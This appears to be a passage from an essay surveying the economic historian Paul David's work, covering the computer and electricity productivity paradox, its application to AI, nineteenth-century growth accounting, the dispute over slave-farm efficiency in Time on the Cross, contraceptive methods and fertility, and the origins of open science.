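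David and Wright had doubts about the concept of general purpose technologies. Other economists' lists of them had grown to include lasers, railways and mass production, and they worried that history might be too short to contain so many separate revolutions.

### Were computers late?

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) asked whether computers had been disappointing by historical standards. He estimated how much each technology added to annual economic growth, counting investment in the new equipment, efficiency gains in making it, and, for electricity in the 1920s, wider gains among its users.

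| Technology | Period | Percentage points of growth a year |
|---|---|---:|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1991–95 | 0.79 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

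By these figures, computers and communications equipment were contributing far more than steam had and at least as much as electricity had before anyone noticed a surge. Crafts concluded that the paradox came mostly from unrealistic expectations. A new kind of equipment can't add much to growth while it is a small part of the economy's capital.

The comparison with electricity is less secure than the one with steam. Statisticians had adjusted the prices of computers for quality improvements, but not those of electric motors. Crafts thought that removing the adjustment for computers would leave the two technologies roughly level before 1995. His estimate for the 1920s also includes 0.7 points of wider gains taken from David and Wright's own statistical work, so it can't independently confirm their account.

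David replied that the argument about small shares explains why computers added little, but not why TFP growth fell so far. He was right, but the fall is also a problem for his own account. If a technology's benefits haven't arrived yet, growth should stay where it was. Measured growth would fall only if the transition itself slowed it or the statistics missed more of the output than before.

David argued that firms spent time and money on retraining and reorganisation, which the national accounts did not count as investment. Many firms also used personal computers as terminals for their old mainframes. David compared this to group drive, because it added new equipment without much change in how people worked. General-purpose software then gave office workers new tasks, such as formatting reports, that did not necessarily make the office more productive.

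David found that the growing share of hard-to-measure services could explain only about 12 per cent of the slowdown in labour productivity. He thought new products were a bigger problem, since official price indexes tended to miss the steep early fall in their prices. By his preliminary estimate, this took an extra 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year off measured growth between 1977 and 1992. That is substantial, but total factor productivity growth had fallen by about 1.4 points, and some of the slowdown probably had nothing to do with computers.

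### The late-1990s surge and David's warning

American productivity growth then recovered, with output per hour in private business rising by 2.5 per cent a year in 1995–98, compared with 1.5 per cent in the first half of the decade. David had said in 1990 that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, and Guinnane and Wright write that his article "acquired cult status" because it seemed to have predicted the surge. They see parallels with the 1920s. In both periods, labour markets were tight and firms gained most when they reorganised work around the new technology. In the 1990s, they did so through practices such as job rotation and autonomous teams.

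David did not predict that computers would follow the same course as electricity. In the 1990 article he warned "against the dangers of embracing the historical analogy too literally", and ten years later he wrote that the spread of computers did not guarantee a surge in productivity, let alone one on the same timetable as electricity's.

David still defended the comparison against critics, sometimes with figures that could encourage readers to take it literally, which he had warned against. Jack Triplett, an economist who specialised in price measurement, objected that computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices. David replied with estimates that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9 per cent a year in 1987–93, close to the later declines in the price of electricity. He also calculated that computers' share of the services from business equipment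 grew by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. This was almost the same as the 26.2 per cent growth rate in 1899–1914 for the share of factory power from motors running individual machines and tools. But his computer data stopped in 1992, and he extrapolated the last five years. David wrote that such statistical matches were more likely to be coincidences than signs of the same underlying cause.

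### Artificial intelligence

Economists were applying David's argument to AI well before chatbots became popular. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that delays in putting AI to use were probably the main reason it had not raised measured productivity. After David's death in January 2023, a newsletter called *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* applied the argument to newer systems, and noted that the learning and investment an innovation requires could make it seem to lower productivity at first.

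In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Martin Baily and three co-authors distinguished inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity once, from inventions like the dynamo, which keep prompting further inventions. They put generative AI in the second group, and compared it to the microscope because it can help with research. On this view the gains could last, though they expected adoption to take time.

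The history of electricity offers only limited reassurance that productivity growth will last. In David's figures, American manufacturing TFP growth fell from 5.3 per cent a year in the 1920s to about 2 per cent in 1929–37. The Depression makes that comparison unfair, but the productivity surge from computers also faded in the mid-2000s, without a depression and while computers were still spreading. The delay argument is also too easy to use as an excuse, because any disappointing technology might just need more time. It would have better support if firms that reorganise work around AI pulled ahead of firms that merely buy it, and productivity then grew faster across many industries, as it did in the 1920s.

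## Growth, slavery, birth control and open science

In 1967 David published estimates of American economic growth before 1840, a period with so few reliable figures that economic historians called it a "statistical dark age". He pieced together numbers for the workforce and for output per worker in each sector, and called the results "controlled conjectures". They showed no sudden "take-off" of the kind the economist W.W. Rostow had described. According to Guinnane and Wright, later researchers lean more towards an acceleration in the 1850s.

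### More labour, land and capital

In 1973 Abramovitz and David showed that the large residual Abramovitz and Solow had found emerged in the twentieth century. Growth in output per person rose from 1.1 to 1.6 per cent a year over the nineteenth century, and most of the increase came from additional labour, land and capital.

In *The Tale of Two Traverses*, David (2004) broke down the growth in output per person over nearly two centuries. By then he put growth in the early nineteenth century well below 1 per cent a year, which makes the later acceleration larger. The table shows the percentage of growth from each source.

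| Period | Hours worked per person | Capital and land per hour | Quality of labour and capital | Residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1800–1855 | 55 | 22 | – | 23 |
| 1855–1890 | 28 | 49 | – | 23 |
| 1890–1927 | −4 | 27 | 7 | 70 |
| 1929–1966 | −45 | 25 | 36 | 84 |
| 1966–1989 | 33 | 31 | 34 | 2 |

More than half of the growth before 1855 came from more hours of work per head of population, so people's welfare probably improved less than their output. The negative figures for 1890–1966 mean that hours per head fell.

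The residual grew by only 0.37 per cent a year in 1855–90. This seems far too low for a period in which railways created national markets, steam power spread through factories and steel replaced iron. David attributed the low figure to growth accounting, which treats invention and investment as independent when inventions often cause investment. Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of income, and new kinds of machine lead firms to increase their capital per hour of work by 2 per cent a year. The standard calculation attributes 0.8 percentage points of annual growth to capital and none to the inventions, even though firms would not have invested without them.

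David thought nineteenth-century inventions were mostly of this type, saving labour but needing more buildings and equipment. In mining and manufacturing, capital per unit of output rose by 81 per cent between 1870 and 1900. Abramovitz (1993), in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, likewise called the standard accounts misleading and attributed the century's capital accumulation to "capital-using technological progress". A small residual is therefore compatible with rapid invention.

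David used the same argument to explain saving. In a 1977 article he estimated that gross saving rose from about 10 per cent of output before 1834 to 28 per cent in 1889–98. He argued that new technology had made capital goods cheaper and more useful, and that Americans were moving their wealth out of forms that largely bypassed the market, rather than becoming thriftier. These forms included clearing land, raising children and, for slaveholders, increasing the number of people they owned.

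Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, offers a partly different explanation for the period after the Civil War. Emancipation wiped out a large share of slaveholders' wealth, and southerners saved more to replace it. On Robert Gallman's revised figures, investment in physical capital jumped from less than 15 per cent of national output to well over 20 per cent. Counting the growth of slave wealth as investment still leaves a rise from 16 to 22 per cent, so a change in the form of southern saving can't account for the jump. But emancipation can't explain any increase before the war.

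Only 10 to 15 per cent of American men born in the 1890s finished high school, compared with nearly half of those born after the First World War. Firms were also spending more on research and training. When David calculated the twentieth-century residual, he adjusted for schooling but not for these other investments, and he suspected that leaving them out exaggerated the acceleration in productivity.

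### American minerals

By the early twentieth century the United States was the world's leading producer of almost every major industrial mineral, and its manufactured exports made unusually heavy use of minerals. David and Wright argued in 1997 that geology could not explain this lead, which emerged only between about 1870 and 1910.

They pointed instead to intensive exploration, which the law on public land made easy, and to the maps and surveys of the US Geological Survey. Several states also ran competing schools for mining engineers. Growing demand from industry gave prospectors a reason to keep looking, and each new supply encouraged manufacturers to develop products and methods that used more minerals.

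Geology must have mattered, but prospectors later found large mineral deposits in many other countries, which suggests that much of the American advantage came from searching earlier and more thoroughly. This makes minerals an awkward case for growth accounting, because the "land" that contributed to growth was partly a product of public research and education.

### The efficiency of slave farming

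David's doubts about what the residual measures were also central to his best-known dispute within economic history. In 1974 Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman published *Time on the Cross*, a two-volume study of American slavery. They reported that southern slave farming was 35 per cent more efficient than northern family farming, and attributed the difference to large-scale operation, good management and intensive use of labour and capital. They also described the typical enslaved field hand as "harder-working and more efficient than his white counterpart".

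Fogel and Engerman called slavery sinful and denied trying to defend it. They wanted to refute the belief that black Americans had achieved nothing under slavery. But readers could easily take "efficient" as praise, and the book's first volume didn't explain what the word meant.

Northern farms grew no cotton, so Fogel and Engerman could not compare physical output directly. They valued each region's 1859 crops and livestock at national prices, and divided by the inputs:

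efficiency index = value of output ÷ weighted average of labour, land and capital

Fogel and Engerman's index is total factor productivity with output measured in revenue. David and Temin (1974), in *Slavery*, were among the first to criticize it. They argued that the index could not measure how hard or how well anyone worked. Two equally diligent farmers will get different scores if one has a more valuable crop. A review in The New York Review of Books made the same objection, calling the index "inherently unable to support" the conclusions that Fogel and Engerman drew from it.

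In 1976 David, Temin, Wright, Sutch and the historian Herbert Gutman published *Reckoning with Slavery*, in which they tried to reproduce every important calculation in the book. They and others found several reasons to think that the index favoured the South:

- **The year.** Cotton yields were exceptionally high in 1859, but the price held up. Suppose cotton brought in 60 per cent of a plantation's revenue and a normal crop was a quarter smaller. At the same price, revenue would be 15 per cent lower, and a 35 per cent lead would shrink to about 15 per cent.
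- **Labour.** Fogel and Engerman counted an enslaved woman as a fraction of a prime male hand, and Wright argues that the fraction was much too low. Undercounting labour makes a farm look more productive.
- **Land.** They used its cash value. Northern land was expensive partly because it was close to railways, so northern farmers appeared to be using more land than they were.

According to Kirkus Reviews, the critics in *Reckoning with Slavery* also disputed the claim that treating enslaved people relatively well was profitable, and the inference that owners therefore did so. They added that playing down the hardship also played down what enslaved people had achieved in spite of it.

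Fogel and Engerman recalculated their results in 1977 to remove the effect of location on land values. David and Temin replied that the correction had removed land from the calculation altogether. In 1980 Fogel and Engerman said that their critics had asked for exactly this correction, but Sutch denies this. Fogel and Engerman dropped the claim about the quality and diligence of enslaved workers but continued to defend the index.

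They now put more weight on scale, arguing that the advantage belonged to farms with at least 16 enslaved people, where owners could organise gangs that forced one another to keep up, as on an assembly line. Wright had already found that the advantage of size disappeared when he held the mix of crops constant. He has since argued that planters were abandoning the gang system by 1840.

Sutch was one of the critics, so his account of these exchanges isn't neutral. Still, he cites Fogel's later concession that the calculations had not established that planters managed better or that the people they enslaved worked better. The critics won that argument. Whether large slave farms got more physical output from their inputs is still unsettled, because later studies using different statistical methods have reached conflicting results.

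The Economic Historian's *Slavery, Power, and Cliometrics* (2020) describes another explanation for why slavery was profitable, which Wright has developed. Owners had property rights in workers, so they could buy them and force them to move to places where nobody was available for hire. They could also send everyone into the fields when work was most urgent. Slaveholders could profit from these powers even if enslaved workers produced no more per hour than free workers.

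### Birth control with unreliable methods

David regarded contraception as a technology whose spread needed explaining, like the reaper's. White American women who married around 1800 and stayed fertile until menopause had about eight children on average. By the 1910s the comparable figure was about 3.3. In *Rudimentary Contraceptive Methods and the American Transition to Marital Fertility Control, 1855-1915*, David and Sanderson (1986) estimated that 35 per cent of native-born white couples who married in 1860–64 successfully limited their families, compared with 57 per cent of those who married in 1885–89 and 76 per cent in 1910–14.

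The puzzle was how they managed it with douching, withdrawal and early condoms. Some scholars doubted that such methods could have worked and suggested that venereal disease had made many couples infertile. David and Sanderson tested this with a model of a fertile couple over 20 years, or 240 months:

expected births = 240 ÷ average months between births

Each interval includes nine months of pregnancy, seven months before the woman can conceive again, an allowance for miscarriages, and the wait for the next conception, which contraception lengthens. The results below assume that the couple has intercourse six times every 24 days, at random, and that a woman can conceive on three days of each cycle. The middle two columns follow from the model's equations.

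| Failure rate each time | Chance of conceiving per month | Months between births | Expected births |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No contraception | 14.2% | 25.5 | 9.4 |
| 25% | 4.3% | 45.2 | 5.3 |
| 12.5% | 2.2% | 71.7 | 3.35 |

A couple using condoms of 1930s quality would have a failure rate of about 25 per cent if they went without one on 24 per cent of occasions, and about 12.5 per cent if they went without on 11 per cent. Even a method that modern couples would think useless could therefore prevent several births over a marriage.

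Less frequent intercourse made these methods more effective. If couples had intercourse four times in 24 days, the same two failure rates imply 4.1 and 2.4 births. Clelia Mosher, who began interviewing married women about their sex lives in the early 1890s, found that those of childbearing age typically had intercourse three or four times a month. At that frequency, a 25 per cent failure rate gives roughly the 3.8 children that the 1910 census implies for mothers married to professional men.

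David and Sanderson called this a consistency check. Mosher's sample was small, and they estimated each method's failure rate from patients of a Bronx birth control clinic in the 1930s. They assumed that nineteenth-century products were worse, but had to guess by how much. The model shows that couples could have reduced the size of their families this much without widespread infertility, which is enough to answer the sceptics. It does not show which methods most couples used.

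Couples could practise "stopping", which means having the children they want and then trying to have no more, or "spacing", which means reducing the chance of pregnancy throughout the marriage. Stopping works badly with an unreliable method because it leaves many years in which the method can fail. On the model's averages, a couple using no contraception would have three children in about six and a half years. If they then used a method with a 12.5 per cent failure rate for the rest of the 20 years, they could expect another 2.3, or 5.3 in all. If they used the same method from the start, they could expect 3.35.

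Many demographers doubted that long gaps between births were deliberate family limitation. A mother might breastfeed longer to keep her baby healthy, for example, which also delays the next pregnancy. Other couples may have had trouble conceiving. David and Sanderson acknowledged that their indirect evidence could not reveal motives, or even distinguish couples who wanted a gap from couples who tried to stop having children early and failed.

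David and Thomas Mroz tried to get around this in a 1989 study of French villages between 1749 and 1789. If parents didn't care how many children they ended up with, the chance of another birth should not depend on which of their children had survived. A birth soon after a child's death could mean that the parents wanted a replacement, but the death of a nursing baby also makes the mother fertile again sooner. A response to the sex of the surviving children avoids that problem. David and Mroz concluded that deliberate spacing was significant. Their evidence of intention is better than long gaps alone, though it comes from France rather than the United States.

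### The origins of open science

David's work on science began with incentives. He and Dasgupta argued that academic science exists to add to the stock of knowledge, whereas commercial research exists to earn money from it. Academic scientists get credit for being first, and have to publish to claim it. Publication lets others check the result and build on it. A company that publishes may help its competitors, so it has a reason to keep its results secret. Dasgupta and David thought society needed both systems, because companies use knowledge that they would have little reason to produce and give away.

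David came to think that this explained why open science was useful but not how it arose. He called such explanations "fairy tales", because no group of wise men had ever met to design the system. He published his own explanation in short form in 1998 and at length in 2008. It began with the courts of Renaissance Europe, where kings and nobles competed to sponsor scientists, as they did musicians and artists, partly for practical help and partly for prestige.

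As science became more mathematical, patrons could no longer judge candidates for themselves. They turned to well-known scholars elsewhere for advice, so a scientist who wanted a good position needed a reputation among other scientists and had to let them see his work. Scientists could also seek support from several patrons, which made a reputation beyond one court more valuable. David used game theory to show that potential rivals could keep sharing their results if they expected to deal with each other repeatedly and could punish anyone who didn't cooperate.

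This plausibly explains why patrons wanted famous scientists, but it fits patrons who sought prestige better than those who sought practical help. A prince gained no prestige from a brilliant mathematician nobody had heard of, but he had good reason to keep a new fortress design secret. David's 2008 article documents that many early scientists also worked in the practical arts, so the conflict between publicity and secrecy must have been common.

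David called open science a "fragile bequest from the past" and considered it an example of path dependence, because modern research still relied on norms that had grown out of aristocratic rivalry. He worried that erasing the line between public science and private technology would leave less room for exploratory research. Professors who took private funding might be less willing or able to release their results promptly, and universities were claiming property rights in discoveries made on campus. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 had let American universities patent the results of federally funded research. David warned European governments against copying the American approach, citing evidence that it delayed public access to new findings. He also feared an "anticommons", in which so many people own pieces of knowledge that researchers struggle to get all the permissions they need.

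The usual argument for university patents is that a company may not pay to develop a discovery if rivals can copy the result. Evidence of delays shows that patents do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit of encouraging development. David's argument is strongest for research tools and basic findings, which many people can use without much further development.

Coriat, Orsi and Weinstein (2025), in *Open Science, Paul David, and the commons*, find that David returned to open science throughout his career. They argue that the internet gave this work a new direction, as he began to see shared digital resources as a way to renew open science while intellectual property law threatened it. He favoured licences through which researchers would agree to share their intellectual property, and advised Science Commons, a project that Creative Commons launched in 2005 to promote such sharing.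 David wanted governments and funding agencies to encourage these agreements. Their encouragement would probably be needed, because a university that expects large royalties has little reason to give them up voluntarily.
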